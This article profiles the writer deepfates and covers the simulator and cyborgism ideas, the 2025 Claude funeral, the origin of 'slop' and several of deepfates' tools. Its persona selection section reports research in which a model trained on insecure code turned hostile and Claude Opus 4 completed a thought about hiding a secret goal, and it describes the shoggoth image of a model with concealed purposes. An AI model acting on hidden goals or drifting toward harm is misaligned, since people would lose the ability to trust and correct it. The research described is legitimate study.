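# The writer and programmer deepfates on language models and AI culture

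## Who deepfates is and the online circles they write for

deepfates is the pseudonym of a writer and programmer in San Francisco who makes software, fiction, jokes and public events with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and by repeating that prediction it can write and converse. deepfates posts on X and Bluesky. People outside those sites know them mainly for a post of May 2024 that helped make "slop" the common word for unwanted AI-generated content.

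In the README of a GitHub profile opened in June 2024 and evidently revised since, deepfates (2024) describes themselves as an "AI engineer, writer, and concept artist" whose bots, memes and events have reached hundreds of millions of people. They don't break down that figure, which probably depends on counting views of posts.

### From Replicate to Upward Spiral

From 2023 to 2025 deepfates was "hacker in residence" at Replicate, a company that hosts AI models so that other programmers can run them. In *Hacker in Residence*, an account of the job on their site, they describe the task as keeping Replicate weird. They wrote the newsletter, ran the company's Twitter account, organized eight events and published more than forty models. They credit themselves with doubling the company's growth rate, a claim no one can check without Replicate's own figures. Cloudflare bought the company in November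 2025.

By then deepfates had moved to Upward Spiral, where they research what they call human-AI alignment. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and in *Member of Technical Staff* deepfates complains that much of the research on it is about control, by which they mean making a model follow instructions and locking in human preferences. Their own subject is "coevolution", meaning what happens as people and AI systems change together. Day to day, they build interfaces on a platform called Loria for producing and sorting synthetic data (text that models write and developers use to train other models) and for training a model to have a particular character. They list experiments but report no measurements, so for now coevolution is better read as a research direction than as a finding. deepfates lists the job as running from 2025 to "Current", but the entry is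 undated, so it is unclear whether they still held it in late 2026.

Upward Spiral has ties to Andy Ayrey, the researcher behind Truth Terminal, a bot that was briefly famous in October 2024. Agnew recounts the bot's history in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project. Ayrey took Llama 70B, a model anyone can download and alter, and fine-tuned it on conversations with a modified Claude Opus. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to give a model a style or skill.) The bot posted on X about how ideas spread. Cryptocurrency traders created a token in response to its posts, the price rose sharply, and the share allotted to the bot was soon worth over a million dollars.

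Ayrey concluded from this that, because models learn from public text, the memes people put out today "become tomorrow's souls", and anyone who wants better models should add a great deal of good material to that text. Ayrey spoke of several trillion "aspirational" tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). deepfates does not mention Ayrey when describing the job, but it involves making data, sorting it and training characters on it, which is close to what Ayrey's plan would require.

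deepfates' own output is scattered. Their site, deepfates.com, holds the account of their career, and GitHub holds code. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, deepfates had 37 models, five datasets and only 26 followers when the profile was copied, so whatever large audience they have is somewhere else. The same profile gives a handle, apparently the one for Bluesky, that consists of "deepfates.com" five times in a row. Bluesky lets people use a web domain they own as a user name, and the owner of a domain can stack as many prefixes in front of it as they like, so the name is a joke that also happens to work.

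Short public posts suit the way deepfates works, because one post can be an announcement, a joke and a sign-up sheet. When deepfates helped organize a funeral for a retired AI model in 2025, the invitation was a post on X, and people replied to it to get in.

### This part of Twitter

TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter", is a loose network of people who follow each other on X. Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot* describes it as a decentralized community, mostly on X, whose members discuss ideas, science and technology and post memes and jokes.

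Venkatesh Rao, whose blog Ribbonfarm was important to several of these groups, dates TPOT's beginnings to late in the period from roughly 2014 to 2018. Rao traces it partly to "postrat Twitter", which Rao's co-blogger Sarah Perry had started. The rationalists are a community centred on the forum LessWrong who try to reason better with tools such as probability theory. Postrats, or post-rationalists, are broadly people who spent time around that community and then came to rely less on its methods. Later members came to treat Ribbonfarm as a founding influence, and Rao finds this rewriting of history somewhat awkward. Rao's account is easier to trust because Rao had some standing to gain from that story and plays it down.

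The members share manners more than doctrine. *Christine's Guide to (one of many) TPOT(s)* (christineist, 2022), a member's handbook from July 2022, consists mostly of advice about conduct. The "one of many" in its title acknowledges that other members would draw the boundary elsewhere. The guide advises newcomers to follow people who discuss something they care about, reply in a friendly way, share art or a passage from a book, and make jokes. After several good exchanges, they can move to private messages and then to meeting in person. The network has its own stock phrases, such as "you can just do things", and a yearly gathering called Vibecamp.

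Rationalists and postrats disagree mostly about what counts as good evidence. Rationalists who have gone to the meetups complain that some of the people there take astrology or karma seriously and gain nothing from it, while the sensible ones reason just as rationalists do and have only dropped the name. Postrats would answer that the rationalist method misses things. Nobody has the authority to settle the matter, because there is no formal membership.

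There is little public evidence that deepfates belongs to TPOT in particular. They liked a dataset called "bluesky_tpot" on Hugging Face, which shows interest but not much more, and press reports about them do not use the term. Their place in a neighbouring circle of people fascinated by language models in their own right is much better documented, and the funeral is the best evidence for it.

Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Sonnet model on July 21, 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse on August 2 to mourn the Claude 3 models. Robison's WIRED article, *Claude Fans Threw a Funeral for Anthropic's Retired AI Model* (2025), describes a mannequin under mesh fabric on a stage, with flowers and a bottle of ranch dressing at its feet, and eulogies followed by hymns that turned into AI-generated mock Latin.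 Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI came, and one organizer told the crowd that Claude had persuaded her to leave college and move to the city. Robison does not name deepfates, but Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Sonnet AI* (2025), a copy of a Mashable report, names the account @deepfates as one of the organizers and quotes the account's later announcement that the resurrection had worked.

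It had not, as both reports pointed out, and Claude 3 Sonnet was still unavailable. Alongside the event, deepfates built a project called Claude Lives with Anima Labs, one of the co-hosts, and presents it in *Member of Technical Staff* as the only remaining way to talk to the model, without explaining how it works. The evening was plainly a joke, though at least some of the people giving eulogies plainly took it seriously. deepfates' work is often both joking and serious in this way, and it is easier to follow with some knowledge of the theory that the other co-host, a pseudonymous writer called janus, had published three years earlier.

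### Simulators and cyborgs

In 2022 janus argued on LessWrong that a language model is best understood as a simulator, starting from how it produces text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text so far is a letter from a homesick sailor, the likely continuations are things a homesick sailor would write. So a model that predicts well has to keep track of who is supposed to be writing, what that person knows and what they want.

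janus's step was to separate the thing that does the predicting from the characters who turn up in the predictions. The characters, which janus called simulacra, can have aims and opinions. The model can write both sides of a quarrel, so it makes little sense to ask which side it is on. ukc10014 (2023), in *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the subject, puts the point in terms of older ideas about what AI might be: an agent that pursues goals, an oracle that answers questions or a genie that carries out commands. A simulator can imitate any of these without being one. On this view the polite assistant in ChatGPT is also a character, one that developers have trained the model to play nearly all the time. deepfates once turned the arrangement around by training a model to play the user and make demands of the human.

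Cyborgism is a plan for using models that follows from this. Nicholas Kees and janus proposed it, also on LessWrong, and by 2023 people in two training programmes for AI safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, were working on it. ukc10014 explains the aim as using a model's abilities while a person keeps control of the dangerous parts, namely agency, planning and the choice of goals. The person works on the text with the model and corrects its course as they go, instead of handing over a task and waiting for the answer.

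Suppose a writer begins a story with "The lighthouse keeper opened the letter and" and asks a language model for three continuations. The keeper weeps in the first, recognizes their own handwriting in the second, and puts the letter in the stove in the third. The writer picks the second, cuts a weak sentence from the end, and asks for three more continuations from there. After ten rounds, the writer has chosen one of 59,049 (3^10) possible paths, not counting the cuts. The writer has directed the story even though the model wrote nearly every word.

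Ayrey describes running Truth Terminal in much the same way. "I select branches," Ayrey told Agnew, which means finding the parts that stand out, generating completions from them and moving towards whatever seems new. A person was therefore choosing among the possible sentences of a bot that some people celebrated as the first AI millionaire. Ayrey was unsure where the agent was, and suggested it might be the model, the ideas or the bot.

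Cyborgists object to how developers usually tune chatbots, which is with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the chatbot's answers, and training pushes it towards the answers they liked. ukc10014 argues that this collapses the range of what the model will write. Someone choosing among branches needs that range, because they can't steer the story if all three letters from the lighthouse end in weeping.

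The plan is also slow, as its supporters concede, because a person has to read and choose at every step. ukc10014 allows that a human and AI together might be considerably less productive than an AI agent working alone. Cyborgism therefore depends on good tools for reading and comparing branches, or on tasks where the choosing is the valuable part, which is more true of fiction than of bookkeeping.

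### The persona selection model

The idea that a model is a source of characters spread from forums to Anthropic, where Marks, Lindsey and Olah restated it in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They claim no originality and list janus among several earlier writers. In their version, a model learns during its first, broad phase of training to simulate all sorts of personas, from real people to fictional robots. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users meet.

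They mostly add evidence, the most striking of which concerns insecure code. Other researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests also began to talk about harming people, though nothing in the training data mentioned that. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would answer an ordinary request with insecure code. Their reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, in that a character's weight after training depends on its weight before training multiplied by how likely that character was to give that answer.

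An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. If the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a competent, honest programmer and a 1% probability that it is a saboteur, and the honest programmer introduces a security hole 1% of the time and the saboteur 90% of the time, then a single insecure answer raises the saboteur's probability to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but there are a great many of them, and as the model shifts toward the saboteur, it also picks up the saboteur's other unpleasant traits.

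The same reasoning explains why the model did not turn generally hostile when researchers trained it on the same answers but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. An honest programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the answer is no longer evidence that the character is bad.

Other evidence comes from experiments. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, it completed the thought by giving the goal as making paperclips. This is the standard example of a runaway AI's goal, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded it. It more likely came from the many stories about dangerous AI in the model's earlier training data. Researchers can also make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive by artificially activating features in the network that respond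 to sarcastic or secretive people in ordinary text.

This is the simulator view with a different emphasis. janus and the cyborgists cared about the whole cast of characters and regretted that tuning hides most of it, while Anthropic, which has a product to ship, cares about getting one character right. The practical advice is still close to Ayrey's, since Marks and colleagues recommend adding more positive examples of AI to training data.

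How much good that would do depends on whether there is anything to the model beyond its characters, a question deepfates leaves open. One picture, common in AI circles, shows the model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. (A shoggoth's tentacle hung from the ceiling at the Claude funeral.) The opposite picture treats the model as something like an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no purposes at all. Character training of the kind deepfates works on is aimed at the right target if the second picture is right, but if the first is right, it would improve only the mask and leave the model's purposes unchanged.

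## How a post by deepfates helped "slop" become the word for unwanted AI content

deepfates' best-known post has nothing to do with simulators or masks. On May 6, 2024, they wrote on X that "slop" was becoming the name for unwanted AI-generated content, just as "spam" had become the name for unwanted email, and that the word was "going in the dictionary". Nineteen months later came Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), the American dictionary publisher's announcement that it had chosen "slop". Coining a word, noticing that it is catching on and spreading it are separate achievements, though, and writers who hand out credit for "slop" tend to run them together.

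### The word before May 2024

The use of "slop" for AI content built on older meanings. The word meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish of any kind. Internet users had their own sense of it well before ChatGPT. In *What is "slop," exactly?*, Read traces that sense distantly to an antisemitic joke word that users of the forum 4chan coined in 2016 and applied to cheap processed food. The YouTuber Pyrocynical and his fans then helped establish the meaning of low-effort content that barely entertains anyone.

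People seem to have started calling AI content "slop" after the first popular image generators came out in 2022. The Star's *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, mentions comments using the word this way on 4chan, YouTube and the programmers' forum Hacker News. The posters were anonymous, so we will probably never know who did it first, if any one person did. A commenter on *Slop*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argued that this isn't a new sense, only an old word for a new thing. Any number of people could have made that connection independently.

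The dated examples start a little later. O'Toole (2024) listed some in *Word*, a message sent to the American Dialect Society's mailing list on May 18, 2024. The earliest is from January 27, when Robert Evans wrote in Rolling Stone that "synthetic information" was "the fancy term for AI-generated slop". Evans didn't explain "slop" and didn't need to, because it was still an ordinary insult and only the adjective "AI-generated" connected it to AI.

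### From X to the dictionaries

deepfates was quoting someone else. An X user called Gabe, with the handle @allgarbled, had complained that every Google search now started with "a wall of LLM slop" that was useless and took up half the screen. (LLM stands for large language model.) Google was then testing AI-written answers above its ordinary results, and only some users saw them. One Man and His Blog's *Stop the Slop* (2024) reproduces both posts and gives Gabe's the credit for changing the language.

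deepfates, whose display name at the time was "google bard", after Google's chatbot, made the complaint general: "Watching in real time as 'slop' becomes a term of art". Gabe had insulted one feature of one search engine. deepfates supplied a definition and a comparison, and the comparison was useful because everyone already knew what to think of spam.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied the post to his widely read blog about language models on May 7. On Mastodon, he called the term a "brilliant neologism". Someone replied that blog companies had used the word for churned-out articles in about 2015, and Willison said he hadn't heard it before. On May 8, he published a longer post, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024), in which he quoted deepfates again and added that it is rude to share AI-generated content you haven't reviewed. His example was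 an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see sight.

The word then spread mostly without deepfates' name attached. On May 9 Werdmuller (2024) recommended it to readers as Willison's in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. On May 13 the writer Cory Doctorow used it on X without explaining it, in a complaint about bosses who expect to sell "whatever slop the AI makes". He could have picked it up anywhere. Google added AI answers to its American search results that month, and one of them suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, so many people suddenly had a use for the word.

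The Guardian's article appeared online on May 19 and in print the next day. Hern and Milmo (2024), in *Slop is the new spam Could AI make the internet useless?*, described slop as material that exists mainly to look human-made, earn advertising money and attract search engines. They quoted Willison, who argued that before people had the word "spam", it wasn't clear to everyone that sending unwanted marketing was bad behaviour. He hoped "slop" would make it clear that publishing unreviewed AI content is bad behaviour too.

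In June the linguist Adam Aleksic told the New York Times that "slop" had yet to reach a broad audience but had promise, because people already knew the word and it suited the situation. "Slom", which Willison had proposed for spam made with AI, had neither advantage. Willison (2025) recalled that Oxford chose "brain rot" over "slop" as its word of 2024.

The next year, several organizations chose "slop" or "AI slop" as their word of the year. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop", The Economist chose "slop", and Merriam-Webster followed with "slop" on December 14, 2025. The American Dialect Society also chose "slop" on January 9, 2026, in a vote of more than three hundred people. "AI slop" had been a nominee the year before. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, explained that by 2025 the word could stand alone because people often understood that it referred to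 AI; Evans had needed to spell out that connection two years earlier.

### Who deserves the credit

Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* credits deepfates with popularizing the term. deepfates mentions this on their own site but says Willison was mostly responsible. Willison also plays down his role, writing on Mastodon that he had "helped popularize it a bit" and telling the New York Times that he might have been "quite late to the party". Other outlets leave deepfates out. Fortune (2025) names Willison and the technology journalist Casey Newton, and Xataka On's *The Internet Brought Us 'Spam.' AI Is Bringing Us 'Slop'* says Willison coined the word, which he denies.

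Nobody on this list coined "slop". Evans was using it in January, and the anonymous commenters used it even earlier. deepfates has a good claim to have noticed that the word was becoming a term, since they were the first in O'Toole's collection to announce this and say what it would mean. deepfates' own view of how it spread fits the dates better than Scientific American's. Willison wrote the post that others passed on, and the newspapers went to him for comment.

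But Willison got the word from deepfates. Without that post, he probably would have come across it somewhere else, because Google was about to show AI answers to the whole United States. So the post probably had more effect on when the word caught on and what people took it to mean than on whether it caught on.

Deepfates gives Willison too much credit for the word's meaning. Willison wrote on Mastodon that he had tried to attach "unwanted" to the word to separate slop from more ethical uses of AI. He did promote that adjective, but it was already in deepfates' post. By October 2024, deepfates' account had been deleted and the link to the post was dead, but O'Toole had copied out the post's text and time, 9:21 a.m. An updated copy of Willison's post pointed readers to Gabe's complaint and to deepfates' new handle.

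### Three definitions and one film

For deepfates, slop is "unwanted AI generated content", so whether something counts as slop depends on the person who receives it. Willison's blog post defines slop by what the sender did, as content "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", which he shortens to "both unrequested and unreviewed" in *41 posts tagged "slop"*. Merriam-Webster's editors consider the content itself, which must be "digital content of low quality" made with AI, "usually in quantity".

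Suppose a director spends four months making a ten-minute film with a video model. She throws away nineteen out of twenty shots, recuts the ending twice and checks every frame for extra fingers. Nobody asked for the film, but she posts it, and a recommendation system shows it to 10,000 people. Of those, 9,000 are annoyed and 1,000 watch happily to the end.

By deepfates' definition, the film is slop to the 9,000 but not to the 1,000, and the definition doesn't settle whether the film itself is slop. By Willison's, it is not slop because she reviewed it, even if all 10,000 had hated it. Merriam-Webster's definition depends on the film's quality, which someone would have to watch it to judge. The film could be bad despite four months of care, and the word "usually" leaves it unclear whether a single bad film is enough to count as slop.

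The film also illustrates the difference between "unrequested" and "unwanted". Hardly anyone requests a film before it exists, but 1,000 people wanted this one once they saw it.

A Mastodon user asked Willison how the strange AI images of Jesus and shrimp that filled Facebook could be unwanted if hundreds of thousands of people really liked them. Willison replied that slop is "in the eye of the beholder" and admitted to enjoying some of it himself. His reply roughly matches deepfates' definition, but under Willison's own definition, an image that nobody requested or reviewed is slop however many people like it. Merriam-Webster's editors saw no contradiction in slop being popular, and wrote of the year's slop that "people found it annoying, and people ate it up."

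They also count "workslop", meaning AI-written reports that waste colleagues' time. Willison's short definition doesn't cover a report that a manager requested, even though sending it without reading it is the sort of rudeness he had in mind. His test still has one advantage over the others, because a writer can apply it before publishing. He wanted it partly as a limit on his own use of AI.

### Slop as a name for everything AI makes

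Readers rarely know how much something was checked before it reached them, so they can't use Willison's test as easily and go by how it looks instead. In 2026 LinkedIn introduced a button labelled "Seems Like AI Slop", according to 404 Media's *AI Slop*. Most users couldn't honestly say much more than "seems like". In June, Foley (2026) reported in *"AI slop" has become a harmful insult hurled around with no evidence* that game developers were complaining about people calling games "AI slop" without any evidence that AI was involved.

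In *Slop Style*, Kelly (2026) defines slop as "anything inferior produced by AI", then lists AI-generated emails, homework, journal articles and songs without asking which of them are inferior. Kelly also observes that the giveaway used to be mistakes, such as too many fingers, but can now be that an image is too perfect. Once people treat flawlessness as a sign of slop, the word describes a thing's origin rather than its quality.

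Meanwhile, other people were using the word for things unrelated to AI. In a 2024 passage that Willison quotes, Ryan Broderick applied it to Taylor Swift's many alternate versions of her songs. Read lists "friendslop", for cheap and silly cooperative video games, and contributes "carslop", for SUVs that all look the same. The American Dialect Society's definition allows for these uses because it includes AI only as the typical source.

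Oxford's word for 2026, "slopaganda", returns to the subject of AI. *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (Heaton, 2026) defines it as low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and spread widely online. Its relative frequency rose by 1300% in a year. The definition doesn't include "unwanted", which would hardly fit because propaganda has to appeal to somebody.

A Scientific American article uses history to argue against calling all AI output slop. Cheap printing filled Britain with ballads and chapbooks, many of them drivel, but some inspired Shakespeare and Coleridge. The hack writers of London's Grub Street were known for bad work, yet Samuel Johnson started out among them, and Defoe and Swift wrote for the same market. Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese trained at B-movie studios. The article accepts that most AI output is a pollutant, but argues that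 people who dismiss all of it will miss the few things worth keeping. Dryhurst (2026), in *Why 'AI Slop' Is an Easy Scapegoat*, also thinks half the energy spent complaining could be better used to imagine other ways to appreciate art.

Scientific American says that Willison and deepfates were both careful to specify that not all AI content is slop, but only Willison said so explicitly: "Not all promotional content is spam, and not all AI-generated content is slop." deepfates' post probably implies it with the word "unwanted", because the post compares slop with spam and nobody thinks all email is spam. deepfates also publishes AI-generated work, so they would have had little use for a word that condemned all of it.

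The historical argument has a gap. Coppola got better by making cheap films, but it is much less clear that someone who types prompts all day is learning a craft in the same way. The director with her nineteen rejected shots probably is, but someone who posts two hundred shrimp pictures a week probably isn't, and there are far more pictures of the second kind.

There is also a serious case for the wider use. Read, like the cyborgists, blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, arguing that it pushes AI output toward slop by making it safe, bland and easy to consume. Willison's blog (2025) carries a similar complaint, that slop is "about collapsing to the mode", meaning the most common value in a set. The Ringer (2025) published a different argument, that art is "the authentic response of a human mind to the conditions of its moment". If people want that from art, making AI images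 sharper won't satisfy them.

Time may be the best reason to avoid AI content, which costs almost nothing to make but takes as much attention as ever to judge. If 5 in every 100 AI videos are good, compared with 20 in every 100 made without AI, and each takes a minute to judge, a viewer spends an average of 20 minutes finding each good AI video and 5 minutes finding each good one made without AI. It is sensible for that viewer to skip everything that looks like AI, even though it means missing some good work.

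Read's argument is a reason to skip the director's film, but not to think the film is bad. The argument is strongest against a model's default output and weaker against work in which a person has rejected most of what the model produced. It also isn't specific to AI, since Read calls formulaic screenplays slop too and suggests that generative AI is more a product of a culture of slop than its cause. A human mind did respond to something in the director's film, regardless of what drew the pictures.

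Kelly expects "slop" to lose its force as an insult. People already have AI agents turn technical papers into music videos, and Kelly thinks the results can be amazing, with catchy tunes and smart lyrics. If more AI work gets that good and people still call all of it slop, the word will no longer be useful for warning people what to avoid, which is how deepfates and Willison used it.

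## Search tools, personality clones and fiction made with language models

Three years before the slop post, deepfates wrote memery, a program that searches a folder of pictures by description. In *Memery*, deepfates (2021) describes the problem of finding an image in a huge folder of memes and screenshots when you can't remember its file name or the day you saved it. All you can do is scroll through hundreds of thumbnails and hope to recognize it. With memery you can type "a line drawing of a woman facing to the left", or supply a similar picture, and get back a ranked list.

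The program uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption end up with similar lists. memery computes and stores a list for every picture in the folder. When someone types a query, it computes a list for the query and returns the pictures whose lists are closest.

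Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. The query "dad joke" becomes (0.6, 0.8), a photo of a man grinning beside a barbecue becomes (0.8, 0.6), a scanned receipt becomes (1, 0) and an empty beach becomes (0.8, −0.6). The search compares two lists by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the results. Compared with the query, the barbecue photo scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, the receipt 0.6 and the beach 0. The barbecue photo therefore comes first, and the receipt comes second even though there is nothing funny about it. This kind of search always finds a nearest picture, even in a folder with no jokes.

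deepfates' own demonstration also searches for "dad joke", among 82 images, and takes about four seconds. The top five results all have file names beginning "Wholesome-Meme". That is less impressive than it looks, because the folder is a sample collection of memes and the numbers in the file names go up to 88. It may contain little else, in which case five pictures chosen at random would have looked fine too. deepfates claims only "reasonably good results".

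The memery project had 554 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub by April 2025. Another programmer improved the interface in 2022, but memery remained a tool for people comfortable typing commands. deepfates promised an easier version someday, adding that "since this is a Python project it is hard to predict when".

deepfates writes that humans are amazingly good at recognizing the right image. The program memery narrows thousands of pictures to ten or so, and a person picks one. Cyborgists work with text in a similar way, choosing among a model's continuations, but this comparison is an interpretation. memery is older than janus's essay on simulators, and deepfates presents it as a way to avoid scrolling and a chance to learn a style of programming.

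### From a Twitter archive to training data

On November 17, 2024, deepfates published a script for making a personality clone, a model fine-tuned on one person's writing to answer in that person's manner. *Building a Twitter Clone Using No-Code Tools and Custom Data* includes the announcement on X and a request that apparently prompted it, in which someone asked deepfates for the fastest way to "build a clone of myself like yours" so that their older self could talk to their younger self.

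Others had tried this before, including the programmer thesephist (2022), who had prepared their own writing for GPT-3 two years earlier in *Data prep script to fine-tune GPT-3 on my past writing*. Tweets are particularly hard to use for a clone that can converse, because the archive that Twitter lets people download has everything they posted but very little of what other people said to them.

deepfates got around this by using likes. The archive includes the text of posts that its owner liked, so if the owner liked a post and also replied to it, both halves of the exchange are there. In *Convert your twitter archive into a training dataset and markdown files* (deepfates, 2024), the code loads the owner's posts and likes and leaves everything else alone, including private messages. It then looks for posts that reply to something in this collection and follows each chain of replies upward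 as far as it can. If the owner wrote every post in the chain, the script treats it as a thread. If the chain includes a liked post, it counts as a conversation.

In an invented example, a stranger writes "my sourdough starter died", and the owner likes the post and replies "@stranger did it leave a will? #bread". The script removes the name and the hashtag, then makes the stranger's post the user's message and "did it leave a will?" the chatbot's answer. Above them it adds a standing instruction to the model, by default "You have been uploaded to the internet". Fine-tuning on thousands of such pairs makes the model more likely to reply as the owner would, whereas an ordinary chatbot might offer condolences and advice about flour.

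The script turns a thread into one long message from the chatbot, with no user message before it. It leaves standalone posts out of the training data. Its other output is a set of plain text files that people can read or turn into a website. These files contain the threads, the standalone posts grouped by day, and copies of any pictures.

In a hypothetical account of 10,000 posts, 3,000 stand alone, 1,000 belong to threads, 2,000 reply to posts the user liked and 4,000 reply to posts the user didn't like. The training data would include the threads and the replies to liked posts, 3,000 posts in total. The readable files would include the threads and the standalone posts, 4,000 in total. The 4,000 replies to posts the user didn't like would appear in neither, despite the announcement's promise to extract "all your tweets".

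A tutorial from LangChain, which makes tools for programming with language models, does nearly the reverse, turning each tweet into a message from the AI and filtering out tweets that refer to other tweets, "because it's a bit weird". This is simpler and would suit a bot that only makes announcements. deepfates keeps those tweets because a reply shows how someone responds to another person's remark, which is most of what a conversational clone needs to learn.

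Less than an hour later, deepfates posted a second script, which converts the data to a format commonly used to train open models. It leaves out the standing instruction, so clones trained that way are not told that they have been uploaded to the internet.

### What a clone captures and what it misses

Relying on likes makes the clone's training data friendlier than its owner's actual conversations. People argue on Twitter with posts they would never like, so most of those arguments are missing from the data. Someone who is charming to friends and hostile to strangers would probably get a charming clone. The script also removes friends' names, so the clone can't learn to treat one friend differently from another.

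Other losses are smaller. The script collapses line breaks within a post, which hurts jokes that depend on them, and it leaves pictures out of the training data, so captions appear without the images they refer to. It also mislabels posts that people have liked themselves, because the liked copy replaces the original and the script labels it as somebody else's. If the owner liked the first post of a thread and then continued the thread, the clone would learn to reply to the owner's post as if someone else had written it.

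deepfates described the result as a model fine-tuned "on your personality", but the training data consists of posts. How much of a person that leaves out is the subject of *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026). They distinguish three things people might mean by calling a model someone's twin. On the least demanding, the model only has to produce things the person could plausibly have said, in both style and substance. The other two ask, roughly, for a likeness in how the mind represents things and a likeness in experience. They argue that current systems meet none of the three.

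Annoni and colleagues' case against the first seems too strong for short posts. They say that, ideally, the person would recognize the output as something they might have said. The musician Grimes evidently did when she saw what an AI clone of her was posting on Twitter. Dazed reported that she found it "terrifying" how far the bot had "mastered my internal monologue". But the same clone posted about feeling sunlight on its skin. A model can sound like a person and still be wrong about nearly everything it describes, and tweets are short enough to hide this for a while.

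The comparison with engineering is harder to answer. Engineers use "digital twin" for a model that keeps receiving data from the thing it represents. Annoni and colleagues note that a car's dashboard meets this standard, while a static 3D model doesn't, however precise it is. A clone made with deepfates' script is like the static model because its data ends on the day its owner downloads the archive. That could be a serious fault in the uses that worry Annoni and colleagues most, where a clone serves a grieving family or helps a doctor guess a patient's wishes.

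The person who wanted to talk to their younger self would need a clone that didn't know about everything since. They would have to cut the archive down to the early years by hand, because the script has no option for dates. Inaccuracies would do little harm, because the person lived through those years and could tell when the clone was wrong.

The words "like yours" suggest that deepfates already had a clone that other people knew about. It may have been the chatbot at deeperfates.com. That address also appears in a piece of fiction on deepfates' site, described as a "chatbot avatar", but fiction is poor evidence of what the chatbot was or how well it worked. The request on X is better evidence of how people received the clone, and it shows that at least one person wanted their own.

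A clone also fits poorly with cyborgism, in which a person chooses what the model writes. A trained clone can answer strangers all day without anyone choosing its replies. Talking to a clone of oneself as a way to think is closer to cyborgism, but that was the questioner's plan. deepfates' script would work equally well for either use.

### Models that play the user

Developers train chatbots on conversations in which a person asks and an assistant answers, and the model learns to produce the assistant's side. The archive script puts a human being on that side. By August 2025 deepfates was applying the same method to strangers. Training a model on ordinary chatbot conversations with the two sides swapped makes it talk like the user.

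For this, deepfates used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ai2, a research institute, gathered it between April 2023 and April 2024 by offering the public free access to OpenAI's models without an account. On August 20 and 21, 2025, deepfates uploaded five datasets called "wildchat-reversed" to Hugging Face. The smallest has 500 rows, a size that would suit a trial run, and the largest has about 511,000. An English-only version has 239,000.

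A model trained on this data would write like a particular group of people, those who found a free chatbot on a website for AI developers. It would still differ from a chatbot asked to pretend to be a user. Chatbots are trained to be helpful and tend to write long, tidy messages, while people often ask incomplete questions, forget to mention what they need and then complain about the answer.

Researchers want such models because they can train assistants with them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with a range of simulated users, from a model prompted to act like a user to one fine-tuned on what people had typed in WildChat. They varied only the simulated user, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. This is a sensible way to judge a simulated user, because whether the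 assistant gets better at helping people matters more here than whether the simulated user sounds human. deepfates' datasets, which came out nine months earlier, have had no comparable test.

The same month, deepfates updated a small text model called berduck-qwen2-1.5b. The name refers to Qwen2, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in the version with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Hugging Face showed a count of 5 beside berduck, apparently of recent downloads. The rest of deepfates' collection there consists almost entirely of video models named after films and television series.

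### A secret file on deepfates

*Deep Fates program*, the piece of fiction that mentions deeperfates.com, is a mock dossier in which officials of a secretive foundation try to contain deepfates. They call the threat DF-001 and describe it as "memetic", meaning it spreads from mind to mind as ideas do. The format closely resembles that of the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project whose writers produce dry reports on monsters and cursed objects, starting with instructions for containing them. deepfates attributes the dossier to the Long Now Foundation, a real San Francisco organization that promotes long-term thinking, and invents a "Memetic Resilience Division" for the foundation.

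The officials in the file misunderstand what causes events. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, alarmed people with its strange outbursts in February 2023. In the file, this happens in April, and Sydney is leaking the secrets of DF-001. Ayrey's bot, Truth Terminal, is one of deepfates' agents in the file, and traders buy cryptocurrency a few nanoseconds before anything has caused them to. Vibecamp, the yearly gathering of TPOT, is a recruitment drive, after which three people have the same dream about meeting themselves from another timeline.

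Readers who know the scene can tell the real events from the invented ones and enjoy the contrast, but this is harder for others because Truth Terminal's actual history is barely more believable than the file's version.

The officials can't work out who deepfates is, and suggest a single persona or perhaps a pseudonym that several people share. They report that deepfates, whom they call DF-001, uses AI to write persuasive stories and sends out "Simulacra", janus's word for a model's characters. They have launched a "Protocol Janus" in response. The file is on deepfates' own site, so deepfates presumably wrote it or had a model write it. The prose fits either explanation, since solemn official language is easy for a model to imitate or a person to parody.

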